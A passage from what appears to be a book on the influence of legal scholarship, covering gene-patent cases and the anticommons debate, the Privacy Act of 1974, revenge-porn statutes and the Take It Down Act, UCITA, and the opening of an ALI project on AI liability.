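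Kerr supported Van Buren but filed on his own behalf, and he told the Court that Van Buren's lawyers had framed the question in a confusing way. He also spent several pages on the government's real difficulty. Officials who misuse sensitive data often fall outside the other criminal laws, because the law on transporting stolen property requires something tangible and the law on trade secrets requires a trade secret. Kerr thought Congress should fill the gap. That concession probably made the brief more credible. It also helped his side, because a justice who disliked letting a corrupt policeman go free could reason that Congress was able to fix the problem.

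Epstein, who wrote for industry groups in *Hamidi*, is easier to call an advocate, although his belief in property rights long predated lawsuits over spam. The professors who signed Lemley's brief had no such clients, but they were also asking the court for a particular result. Judges seem to discount both kinds of brief when each side has a reputable scholar, as Werdegar did. An article written before the lawsuit is harder to discount, which may be why she used Burk's article in her holding and discussed the briefs only in the part of the opinion where she declined to act.

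By that standard, Kerr's scholarship had more influence than his advocacy. If he had not filed a brief in 2020, other briefs would still have warned about dating profiles and false names, and the argument about the word "so" was already in the case. His distinction between code and contract is harder to replace. It gave lawyers and judges a short way to describe their disagreement, and Barrett used it to mark the question she was leaving for later. Computer searches like those used in the citation studies would find the 2003 article in her opinion, but most would miss the brief.

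## Gene patents: an economic theory that moved faster than its evidence

The best-known academic argument about gene patents concerned their effect on research, not the wording of the federal patent statute. In 1998 two law professors warned that if too many people owned rights to biological discoveries, useful research might never happen. Economists began testing the warning, but in 2013, before the most direct study of gene patents' effects came out, the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a human gene merely by isolating it. The study was released a year later and found no important effect on later research.

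### What a patent grants and what it cannot cover

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. In return, the inventor has to publish a description of the invention. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and it must fit one of the four categories in Section 101 of the Patent Act: a process, a machine, a manufacture or a "composition of matter", such as a drug or an alloy.

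Judges have added exceptions to section 101, so nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, however much work the discovery took. Einstein could not have patented E = mc². A gene is a harder case, because its sequence exists in nature but a scientist has to separate the gene from the rest of the chromosome to study it.

In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on a bacterium he had altered to break down several components of crude oil. The patent office accepted his claims to the method of making it but refused to let him patent the bacterium itself, because it was alive. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor by five votes to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980).

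Chief Justice Warren Burger relied on the word "any" in section 101, on dictionary definitions, and on congressional reports saying that the law covered "anything under the sun that is made by man". He concluded that whether a thing could be patented depended on whether people or nature had made it, not on whether it was alive. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, also argued from statutes. Congress had passed special laws for plants in 1930 and 1970 and had expressly excluded bacteria from the second, so he inferred that Congress believed the general law did not cover living things.

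Scholarship hardly mattered to either side. Burger cited a patent treatise for background and a 1923 note in a patent journal to show that people had once considered plants unpatentable products of nature. His argument would be just as strong without them. P. J. Federico has a better claim to influence, because he was a principal drafter of the 1952 Patent Act and had used the phrase about the sun in testimony to Congress.

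Burger also refused to consider warnings from scientists, including Nobel laureates, that genetic research might endanger the human race. He wrote that the justices were "without competence to entertain these arguments" and that Congress should hear them. He did make one economic guess, that patents might affect the pace of research but would not determine whether it took place.

### The anticommons

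Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg published *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* in *Science* in 1998. They described an anticommons, in which many people can each keep the others from using a resource, so it is underused. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which farmers overgraze a shared pasture because nobody can keep anyone off it. Heller had taken the idea from Moscow, where shops stood empty because several owners and agencies could each block their use, while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside.

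In biology, the argument starts with universities and companies patenting separate genes, gene fragments and laboratory tools. A firm that wants to develop a drug or a test may need many of these, so it has to find every owner, agree on terms with each and pay them all. Owners may overvalue their own patents, and a university, a start-up and a drug company may want quite different things from a deal. *The Patenting of Research Tools and Biomedical Innovation* restates the argument as a claim that these negotiations may fail and end research that would otherwise have gone ahead. A firm that expects the negotiations to fail may also decide not to start the research.

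The chance of getting every licence falls as the number of owners rises. If each of *n* owners independently agrees with probability *p*, that chance is *pⁿ*.

| Number of owners | Each agrees 99% of the time | Each agrees 95% of the time | Each agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

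The project can fail even if every patent owner agrees to license, because the fees add up. Suppose a firm expects 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. If ten owners each ask for 3 cents, the fees total 30 cents and the firm drops the project, even though it could have paid any one of them.

The table probably exaggerates the danger. Owners who want money gain nothing if the project dies, so a firm can tell the last holdout that everyone else has signed. Firms can also look for a substitute, or use the invention without asking and hope the owner does not notice or care. Heller and Eisenberg's four-page article offered little evidence of how often firms do these things.

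The argument reached policymakers quickly. Eisenberg chaired a National Institutes of Health working group on research tools, which reported in 1998. When the patent office revised its guidelines in 2001, it considered objections that gene patents would hold back research. It demanded better evidence that a claimed gene was useful, but went on granting patents on isolated genes. In 2010 an advisory committee to the US health secretary recommended protecting researchers and providers of genetic tests from infringement suits, but Congress did not act.

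### Breyer's dissent in *Metabolite*

The Supreme Court had a chance to consider the drawbacks of patents on biology in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Metabolite Laboratories, Inc.* (2006). Three university doctors had found that a high level of homocysteine, an amino acid, usually means that a patient lacks one of two vitamins. They patented better ways to measure homocysteine. They also obtained a broader claim, claim 13, which covered using any test to measure it and connecting the result with a vitamin deficiency.

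LabCorp, a testing company, paid 27.5% of its related revenue to use the patented tests, then switched to a test from Abbott Laboratories. A jury found that LabCorp had infringed claim 13 by encouraging doctors to order homocysteine tests, since any competent doctor who saw a high result would think of the deficiency. The trial court calculated damages on about 350,000 tests.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without deciding it. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that claim 13 simply told its user to get test results and think about them. He also explained that the law excludes natural phenomena from patents because patents can discourage research. They can make scientists avoid ideas that someone may own, search patent files, negotiate complicated licences and pay more for information.

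This is close to Heller and Eisenberg's argument, but Breyer did not cite them. He quoted *The Economic Structure of Intellectual Property Law*, by William Landes and Richard Posner, on the "enormous transaction costs" that patents on basic principles would create. He cited an article by Dan Burk and Mark Lemley and a Federal Trade Commission report for the point that the effects of patents differ between industries. The report discussed the anticommons among other problems, so the idea could have reached him indirectly.

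Breyer's own earlier scholarship was a closer source. In *Photocopies, Patents, and Knowledge Transfer*, Karshtedt finds Breyer's reasoning about patents "strikingly similar" to part of *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*, which Breyer wrote as a professor more than forty-five years before Karshtedt's article. There he argued that copyright made technical papers harder to duplicate and so kept scientists from benefiting from one another's research. Henry Manne's course taught judges to look for harms of this kind, but Breyer was writing about them before the course existed.

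### *Mayo* turns the dissent into law

Six years later, Breyer wrote for a unanimous court in *Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus Laboratories, Inc.* (2012). Prometheus controlled patents on a method of adjusting the dose of thiopurine drugs, which treat diseases such as Crohn's. Under the method, doctors gave the drug and measured a by-product in the patient's blood. A reading below about 230 units suggested that the dose might need to be raised, and one above about 400 suggested that it might need to be lowered. The Mayo Clinic had bought Prometheus's tests, but in 2004 it announced its own test with an upper limit of 450, and Prometheus sued.

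Breyer treated the link between the blood level and the right dose as a law of nature. A valid patent had to add something inventive to that law. Doctors already gave the drug and measured the by-product, so these patents added only routine steps and an instruction to apply the law. Breyer also worried that the patents would obstruct better treatment advice, including Mayo's, that combined Prometheus's figures with later discoveries.

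The opinion cites more scholarship than the dissent did. It cites Eisenberg, but for a 2012 article on how the parts of the Patent Act fit together. Breyer's main source on the danger to later research was *Life After Bilski*, in which Lemley and three other professors argued that courts should ask how much future work a patent would obstruct. Prometheus made a similar argument, saying that its patents covered only a few narrow correlations. Breyer shared the professors' concern but rejected their test. He thought judges were badly placed to sort important laws of nature from minor ones, and preferred a flat ban on patenting any of them. One of the professors, Michael Risch, had earlier published *Everything Is Patentable*, and Breyer noted his change of mind.

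Medical associations, including the American Medical Association, told the Court that patents like these would create "a vast thicket of exclusive rights". Economists had used "patent thicket" for some years to describe overlapping patents, so an academic idea may have reached the Court through that brief. But Breyer quoted the associations only to show that experts disagreed with Prometheus, which had argued that diagnostic research was expensive and needed protection. He left the policy question to Congress.

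### *Myriad* and the two kinds of DNA

Myriad Genetics had found the location and sequence of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. An average American woman has a 12 to 13% risk of developing breast cancer, but certain mutations in these genes raise it to between 50 and 80%. Myriad's patents covered the isolated genes and, in one claim, any stretch of at least 15 of the about 80,000 chemical units that make up BRCA1. Anyone testing a patient had to isolate the DNA first. Myriad sent warning letters to the University of Pennsylvania's testing laboratory and to Harry Ostrer, a doctor who sent it samples, and the laboratory stopped testing.

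In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union organised a lawsuit on behalf of Ostrer, other doctors, patients and medical groups. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that isolating a gene was not inventing it. Myriad argued that cutting the chemical bonds at each end of the gene created a new molecule. Thomas answered that a competitor could then avoid the patents on whole genes by isolating the gene with one extra pair of DNA units attached. Myriad would obviously object to that, he reasoned, because it wanted to own the information in the gene, which occurs naturally.

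The Court did allow patents on complementary DNA (cDNA), a laboratory copy that leaves out the parts of a gene that do not code for proteins. Thomas reasoned that a technician who makes cDNA creates something new, even though the order of its units comes from nature.

| Opinion | Academic writing it cites | What the writing is cited for |
|---|---|---|
| *Chakrabarty* majority (1980) | A 1923 journal note; a patent treatise | The history of plant patents; the meaning of words |
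| *Metabolite* dissent (2006) | Landes and Posner; Burk and Lemley; others | The cost of patents on basic principles; differences between industries |
| *Mayo* (2012) | Lemley and colleagues; Landes and Posner; Eisenberg; others | The danger to later research; the structure of the Patent Act |
| *Myriad* (2013) | A biology textbook | A rare way in which viruses copy genes |

None of these opinions cites the 1998 article. But *Myriad* repeats *Mayo*'s warning that patents on basic tools could "inhibit future innovation premised upon them", so the economic argument remained in use after the opinions no longer referred to economists. Transformative use spread through the courts in a similar way, but the first Supreme Court opinion on it named Leval.

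### How much the theory mattered

The facts of the three later cases don't fit the anticommons theory well. LabCorp, Mayo and the Pennsylvania laboratory each faced one patent owner, and knew who it was. Myriad's opponents complained that a single company controlled testing, which is an ordinary monopoly problem. A laboratory that wanted to test for dozens of genes at once would have been a better example, but none of these cases centred on one.

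The Court's treatment of cDNA also suggests that the effect on research was not its main concern. cDNA contains the same protein-coding information as the natural gene, so a patent on it could also hinder later research. A court concerned mainly with that effect would have had to explain why it allowed one patent and not the other. Thomas instead relied on the fact that cDNA does not occur in nature, a distinction he took from older cases.

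He relied mainly on *Chakrabarty* and on *Funk Brothers Seed Co. v. Kalo Inoculant Co.* (1948), in which the Court had refused a patent on a mixture of natural bacteria that helped crops take up nitrogen. The fear of blocking later inventors dates back at least to 1854, when the Court rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electric current to print letters at a distance, partly because someone might find a simpler method.

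The government's brief was probably more important than any article. The patent office had granted gene patents for years, and Myriad asked the Court to defer to that practice. But the Justice Department argued in both the appeals court and the Supreme Court that isolated DNA was not eligible for a patent. It accepted that cDNA was eligible, and the Court drew the same line. Thomas cited the brief as a reason not to defer to the patent office. In *Mayo*, however, the Court had rejected the government's argument that weak claims should be left to the rules on novelty and obviousness. Breyer wrote that this would make the exception for laws of nature "a dead letter".

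Heller and Eisenberg may have influenced the people who brought the case against Myriad or the officials who changed the government's position. That would be hard to prove, and patients who could not get a second test had their own reasons to sue. The evidence for the influence of economic reasoning in general is stronger, since Breyer quoted Landes and Posner in both of his opinions. Yet he wrote in *Mayo* that the danger to research "simply reinforces" a conclusion he had already drawn from precedent.

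### What the studies found

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen published an early test of the theory in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), a volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. They conducted 70 interviews with people at biotechnology firms, drug companies and universities. Almost nobody could name a worthwhile project that patents on research tools had stopped. Firms bought licences, found substitutes or went to court, and many researchers used patented tools without permission.

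In a 2005 survey, Walsh, Cohen and Charlene Cho found that about 1% of academic biomedical researchers had been delayed by more than a month because of other people's patents on knowledge they needed. None reported abandoning a project for that reason, and only about 5% regularly checked for patents.

These results are strong evidence that academic research was not coming to a halt. They are weaker evidence about projects that nobody started, which interviewers cannot easily find. Researchers can also ignore patents only while the owners tolerate it, and Myriad had not tolerated it from the Pennsylvania laboratory.

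Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, looked for smaller effects. They took 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. Because the patent office takes years to decide, other researchers could read each paper for some time before the patent existed. Murray and Stern tracked how often each paper was cited before and after the grant, and compared this with citations of papers in the same journal whose findings were not patented. The grant reduced citations by 9 to 17%. This suggests that patents modestly deterred follow-on research, although some researchers may have continued the work and left out the citation to avoid drawing the patent owner's attention.

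Williams (2012), *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found a larger effect. Celera, a private company, had raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It controlled the use of the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and anyone could use them freely. Heidi Williams compared later research and product development on these genes with work on genes that had always been public, and found that Celera's control reduced it by about 20 to 30%. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* a few months before *Myriad*, Williams (2013), concluded that the reduction persisted after the restrictions ended.

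This finding was the best support yet for the worry behind the Court's decisions. It showed that restricting access to genes could hold back research, but it did not test the effect of gene patents or of having many owners, because Celera was a single owner that had protected its data mainly through contracts with users rather than patents.

The Digitopoly blog post *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) reports that earlier work had suggested intellectual property might reduce follow-on innovation by more than 30%. It also describes the first presentation, at a conference that summer, of a new study by Williams and Bhaven Sampat that looked at gene patents themselves.

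Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later scientific research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. Simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would therefore mislead, because scientists would have done more work on the patented ones anyway.

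They dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they compared genes in applications the patent office granted with genes in applications it refused. Second, they used differences between patent examiners. Suppose one examiner grants 80% of applications and a colleague with a similar mix of cases grants 60%. If patents discouraged research, scientists should do less later work on the genes in the first examiner's applications. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation.

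The results may differ from Celera's because a patent publishes the gene's sequence, while Celera's contracts limited who could use and share the data. Myriad also enforced its patents unusually hard, but even if this stopped several laboratories from offering a test, a study of thousands of genes could still find no average effect.

### Whether the decisions need the economics

The justices decided *Mayo* and *Myriad* before the most relevant study was done. They also cited none of the studies available by 2012, which included interviews that found few blocked projects and citation data that showed a modest effect. Breyer knew that the effects of patents varied by industry, since he had cited evidence of this in 2006. He still preferred a single rule for every field, because judges could apply it without measuring anything.

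That choice makes the rule difficult to correct. A company that loses a patent under *Mayo* cannot win it back by showing a judge Sampat and Williams's results, because the rule does not depend on proof of harm in the particular case. Burger had avoided this risk in *Chakrabarty* by refusing to judge the consequences, though his reading of the statute still had large ones.

The study does not show that the Court should have upheld Myriad's patents, either. It measured how patents affected later work on a gene, and provides little evidence about whether the prospect of a patent encouraged anyone to find the gene. It also did not test claims like those in *Metabolite* and *Mayo*, which covered a doctor's use of a medical correlation.

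Many people who defend the decisions argue that Myriad discovered the genes and did not invent them, so the statute gave it no right to them, whatever the economic effects. Justice Antonin Scalia, who declined to endorse the Court's account of molecular biology, was satisfied that the isolated DNA was identical to the natural kind. Other defenders are concerned with patients. ABA Journal's *Isolated human genes can't be patented, SCOTUS rules* quotes a supporter who expected the decision to give patients greater access to genetic testing. A woman deciding whether to have surgery may want a second laboratory to check her result, even if the patent doesn't affect how many scientific papers are published about BRCA1.

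Myriad's chief executive, Peter Meldrum, replied that the company still had strong protection from its cDNA claims and its patents on methods of using the genes. But competitors began offering BRCA tests almost at once, and Myriad sued some of them. In 2014 the appeals court for patent cases held that the claims Myriad was relying on were also invalid, applying *Mayo* to the method claims.

Both Breyer and Thomas had said that Congress could write different rules. Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in May 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it that October. The bill would replace the exceptions that judges have added to section 101 with its own list. An unmodified gene in the human body would remain unpatentable, but an isolated gene would not count as unmodified, which would reverse the main holding of *Myriad*. The bill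 would also make many diagnostic methods eligible for patents again. It lapses if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Tillis did not run for re-election in 2026, so any later version will need another lead sponsor.

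## Scholars who worked with legislators on data and intimate images

A legislature that dislikes *Myriad* can replace it without finding a precedent or presenting the new rule as a reading of old cases. But a bill needs a text ready to introduce, a sponsor, a coalition stronger than its opponents, and a time when enough legislators care. For New York's privacy statute of 1903, that time came with the anger over *Roberson*. Scholars who change statutes usually also draft bills, testify and join campaigns, so it is hard to separate an article's influence from its author's lobbying. Statutes don't cite articles either, so the evidence has to come from drafts, hearings and shared wording.

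### Computer files and the Privacy Act of 1974

In 1965 a committee of social scientists suggested that the federal government pool its statistical records in one data centre. Members of Congress attacked the idea at hearings the next year, and it was abandoned. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, defined privacy as the claim of people and groups to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Keeping a file on someone could violate that claim even if the keeper never published it, a problem that Prosser's four torts hardly addressed. Arthur Miller, then a law professor at Michigan, concentrated on computers. He testified before Senate subcommittees in 1967 and 1971 and wrote a popular book, *The Assault on Privacy*.

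The list of rules that Congress eventually used came from a committee set up by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, not from either man's books. Willis Ware, a computer scientist, chaired the committee, and Miller was a member. Its July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles. The Privacy Act of 1974 turned each principle into a duty for federal agencies.

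| Principle in the 1973 report | What the Privacy Act requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Agencies publish a notice describing each system | The notices appear in an official journal that few people read |
| People can find out what a record says and how the agency uses it | People can see and copy their own records | Agencies can exempt many police and intelligence files |
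| No new use without consent | Agencies need written consent to disclose a record | An agency may disclose it anyway for a "routine use" it has announced |
| People can correct their records | People can ask for a correction and sue if the agency refuses | Many of the same files are exempt |
| Record-keepers ensure that data are reliable and prevent misuse | Agencies keep records accurate and secure | Damages are available only for intentional or wilful violations |

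CaveBear's *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* calls the report one of the more significant influences on the Act and matches the report's principles to the Act's provisions. Congress thus adopted a committee's text rather than Westin's or Miller's. The phrase also caught on, and the magazine *Creative Computing* (1976) told hobbyists that agencies now had to follow "a code of fair information practices".

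Congress left out much of what the committee wanted. The report recommended a code for all automated systems of personal data, including those of private companies, but the Act covers federal agencies, so a pharmacy could sell its customers' names without violating it. The committee also wanted people to recover damages without proving a financial loss, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that a pilot could not recover for distress under the Act after one agency unlawfully told another that he had HIV.

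The Watergate scandal gave the bill a prominent sponsor and a favorable political moment. Senator Sam Ervin had been investigating government data banks since 1971, and he became famous as chairman of the Senate's Watergate committee. He introduced the privacy bill in 1974, and President Ford signed the final Act on December 31, less than five months after Richard Nixon resigned.

Some law on government files would probably have passed without Westin or Miller, since Congress was already hostile to the data centre before *Privacy and Freedom* came out. Similar rules were also appearing abroad. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, a British committee proposed ten comparable principles in 1972, and Sweden passed a national statute two months before the American HEW report, which had an appendix on the reaction in other countries. The two professors probably did more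 to make computer files a respectable subject for legislation than to determine what the legislation required.

The same dates make it hard to credit the Americans with the rules adopted abroad, because Europeans were already legislating. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines with eight principles that closely resemble the American five. A European treaty followed in 1981 and a European Union directive in 1995. The American list helped give these texts a common vocabulary, but the Europeans applied their rules to private companies, which Congress had declined to do.

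### A model statute against "revenge porn"

Scholars were more closely involved in drafting laws against posting nude or sexual pictures of people without their consent. Existing law gave victims little help. Suing cost money, and the person who had posted the picture often could not pay damages. Copyright helped only victims who had taken the picture themselves, and a federal statute protected websites from most claims over what their users posted.

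In 2013 Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, circulated a working paper on the sharing of intimate images without consent. She compared New Jersey's and Florida's approaches and offered a model state statute (Franks 2013). The next year, she and Citron published a well-known article, *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, in the *Wake Forest Law Review*. They argued that consent depends on context, so a woman who sends her boyfriend a picture has agreed only that he may see it.

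Victims and their advocates were involved from the start. The article thanks four people it calls "indispensable": Holly Jacobs, a victim who founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative; Charlotte Laws, whose daughter's stolen pictures had appeared on a notorious website; and two lawyers from a second victims' group. Citron had interviewed a victim, "Jane", in May 2013, and told her story in the article and in an opinion piece for CNN. Franks later became the Initiative's legislative director. The professors contributed legal drafting and academic standing, and the victims gave legislators a reason to act.

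In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court counted three states with a law against sharing intimate images without consent by 2013 and 39 by 2017. Its opinion put the 2019 total at 46 in one paragraph and 43 in another. South Carolina became the last state to pass such a law in 2025.

Franks wrote in *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (2017) that her model had been the template for numerous state laws and for a federal bill introduced in 2016. This is her own account of her influence, but the Illinois statute gives it some support. The statute applies to anyone who "knows or should have known" that the person in the picture had not consented. According to Simple Justice's *The New Model Revenge Porn Law; Better, But…* (2014), a critical blog post, Franks favoured that standard while Citron wanted prosecutors to prove actual knowledge. The phrase appears in many other statutes, though,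 so it is weaker evidence of influence than the wording that the Court took from Leval in *Campbell*.

### Consent or malice

The main dispute was over motive. Citron and Franks wanted the crime to depend on the lack of consent, whatever the poster's reason, while the American Civil Liberties Union wanted prosecutors to have to prove an intent to harm. In 2014 it sued over an Arizona law without that requirement, on behalf of booksellers and others who feared prosecution for selling newsworthy or artistic nude pictures. Arizona agreed not to enforce the law, and in 2016 the legislature added an intent requirement.

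Suppose a woman sends her boyfriend a nude picture, which later appears online without her consent and causes her serious distress.

| Who posts it | Vermont's 2015 law | Illinois's 2015 law | Take It Down Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boyfriend, to humiliate her after they separate | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| His friend, who knows it is private but only wants to amuse people on a forum | No crime | Crime | Crime |
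| A man who gets it from the boyfriend, knows it is private and sells it | Crime, with a higher penalty | Crime | Crime |

New York's legislature sided with the ACLU on this point, even though Franks had helped with the state's first bill in 2013. When the law passed in 2019, Citron and Franks supported it but complained that it did not treat the problem as one of sexual privacy. So legislators could start from a model statute and still remove the part its author cared about most.

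### What the courts cited

Defendants argued that these laws violated the First Amendment. One of them was Rebekah VanBuren, whose case the Vermont Supreme Court decided in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2018). She had found nude pictures that another woman had sent to a man on Facebook. She posted them publicly from his account, and later asked a police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson". The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech, which required the state to show that the law was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

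Vermont's law passed that test. The court took its definition of the problem from Citron and Franks, along with survey figures on the harm, including the finding that over eighty percent of victims reported severe distress and anxiety. It devoted four paragraphs to the history of Warren and Brandeis's article and the privacy torts, to show that American law had long protected private life without violating free speech. It based its main reasoning on Supreme Court decisions that give speech on purely private matters less protection. Vermont's law required an intent to harm or to profit. The court declined to decide whether a law without that requirement would be valid, but it cited Citron and Franks for the view that the Constitution did not make such a requirement necessary.

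VanBuren was not punished. The court later held that the state had not shown that the woman in the pictures could reasonably expect privacy, because she had sent them to a man who was not in a relationship with her and had promised her nothing.

The Illinois court had to address the question that Vermont's had avoided. Bethany Austin's fiancé was exchanging messages with a neighbour, and nude pictures of the neighbour appeared on Austin's iPad through a shared account. After the couple separated, he told relatives that Austin was crazy and no longer did the housework. She responded with a letter and enclosed four of the pictures. The court upheld the Illinois law by five votes to two, even though the law did not require malice.

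The majority cited Citron and Franks, Franks's later article and several other law review pieces throughout. The trial judge had assumed that a woman who texts a nude picture to her boyfriend gives up any expectation of privacy, a view the majority called "refuted by reams of scholarship". Much of that scholarship came from people who wanted these laws and had helped to write them. Two of the articles relied on the same survey for the claim that 4% of American internet users had suffered, or been threatened with, the posting of their intimate images. The Initiative, where Franks worked, had filed an amicus brief in each case.

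The majority's legal reasoning was more questionable. Both sides had assumed that strict scrutiny applied, but the court chose a less demanding test, partly because it thought the law regulated how people obtained and shared pictures rather than what the pictures showed. Yet the law applied only to sexual pictures. Austin's lawyers raised this objection in a petition to the US Supreme Court and also argued that the First Amendment required proof of an intent to harm. The Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

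In 2018 a Texas appeals court struck down that state's law, partly because it did not require a bad motive, but the state's highest criminal court later upheld it. The articles probably helped judges see these pictures as a privacy problem rather than ordinary pornography. They probably did not change the results, since judges could have relied on the privacy torts and the Supreme Court's cases on private speech anyway.

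### Whether the laws needed the professors

New Jersey criminalised sharing intimate images without consent in 2004, before either professor wrote on the subject. Its legislators were targeting people who secretly film others, but they worded the law broadly enough to cover pictures taken with consent. California's law, passed in October 2013, did not cover pictures that victims had taken of themselves, so the state had to amend it a year later. Israel criminalised the practice in 2014 and England in 2015. England's offence required an intention to cause distress, and a new offence created in 2023 removed that requirement.

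Most American states would therefore probably have passed some law. Without a model statute, more of these laws might have had gaps like California's or required malice, and those passed between 2013 and 2017 might have taken longer. Franks has a stronger claim to influence than Westin because she wrote statutory language and worked directly with legislators.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress did not pass the 2016 bill that Franks had helped to shape, and acted only after AI tools had made it easy to forge nude pictures of anyone. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. Its other main Senate sponsor was Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Teenage victims of forged pictures campaigned for the bill, as did First Lady Melania Trump. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump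 signed it in May 2025.

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures, real or forged, of identifiable people without their consent. For pictures of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the picture caused it. This requirement was a compromise between the professors and the ACLU. The Act also requires platforms to remove a picture, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

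The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had promoted the model statute for a decade, welcomed the criminal ban but failed to keep out the removal rule, which it thought dangerous because it was too vague and too easy to abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the Act has no real safeguard against false requests. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. A platform that receives a complaint about a lawful news photograph has two days to check the complaint, and deleting the photograph costs almost nothing.

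The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. FTC (2026) announced a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. The agency had already reminded companies including Meta, TikTok and X of their duties. It then warned twelve sites that use AI to "undress" people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave victims instructions for reporting a platform that misses the deadline.

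Prosecutors won their first conviction under the Take It Down Act in April 2026. The office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, the bill's House sponsor, said that an Ohio man had used more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the man, James Strahler, was sentenced to fifteen years in September. The new law played a smaller part in the case than that sentence suggests. Court Watch also lists charges of cyberstalking and producing child abuse material, and the charge under the Act carries at most two years when the victim is an adult.

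### The software contract law that almost no state wanted

Every state has enacted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model code of business law that the American Law Institute (ALI) writes jointly with a body of state-appointed lawyers, now called the Uniform Law Commission. In the 1990s the two organisations worked on a new part, Article 2B, for licences of software and digital information. Its chief drafter was Raymond Nimmer, a University of Houston professor (not the Nimmer of the copyright treatise).

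Article 2B would have confirmed that customers could accept a seller's terms by clicking a button or opening a package. Terms that customers first saw after paying could also bind them, as long as they could return the product for a refund. Easterbrook had reached a similar result in *ProCD*. Software companies wanted the same rule in every state.

Other professors were among the draft's most effective opponents. Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley worried that standard terms would take away rights that copyright law gives users, for example by forbidding a buyer to study how a program works. In 1998 two contracts scholars, Jean Braucher and Peter Linzer, persuaded the ALI's members to call for fundamental revision of the rules on agreeing to standard forms. Film studios, librarians and consumer groups also had objections.

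In April 1999 the two organisations announced that Article 2B would not become part of the Code, because the subject was not ready for that kind of codification. The ALI had withdrawn its support, which the text needed for inclusion. The Commission went ahead alone that summer and renamed the draft the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA).

Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the Act, both in 2000. The Act let a seller choose which state's law would govern a contract, so a company anywhere could try to impose Virginia's rules on a customer in Iowa. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from that. Many state attorneys general and businesses that bought software opposed the Act. They disliked a provision that would have let a seller disable a customer's program remotely during a dispute. The Commission removed the provision in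 2002, but by then the opposition was well organised. In 2003 the Commission stopped promoting the Act.

The main problem was the lack of a broad coalition, not the drafting method. In 1999 the Commission also approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract or signature is not invalid merely because it is electronic. Every state except New York has adopted it. That law gave banks, shops and customers something they all wanted and took little from anyone, whereas legislators considering UCITA had to choose between software sellers and their customers. Nimmer had a text, sponsors and a wealthy industry behind him, but the loss of the ALI's name showed undecided legislators that experts disagreed.

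The professors who fought UCITA kept nearly every state from enacting it, but had less success in changing how people buy software. The ALI tried again with *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, approved in 2009, which would hold a seller responsible for serious defects that it knew about and hid. Courts have made little use of it. They have mostly enforced terms that customers accept by clicking, so even a buyer in Ohio, which never enacted UCITA, is usually bound by them.

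## Scholars' competing liability rules for AI and the American Law Institute's project

In October 2024 the American Law Institute, which had worked on software law before, began a project on who should pay when AI systems injure people or damage property. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are drafting it, and each has published arguments against broad strict liability. Gabriel Weil of Touro University favors broad strict liability for advanced AI, and would also make developers pay damages for the risk of disasters that have not yet happened.

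### What makes AI hard for tort law

The most capable AI systems run on foundation models, which developers train on so much text and other data that a single model can write, program, answer medical questions and carry out tasks by itself. The American Law Institute's press release *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Geistfeld on why existing doctrines will be hard to apply to such systems. His reasons include the systems' opaque decisions, long supply chains and huge range of uses.

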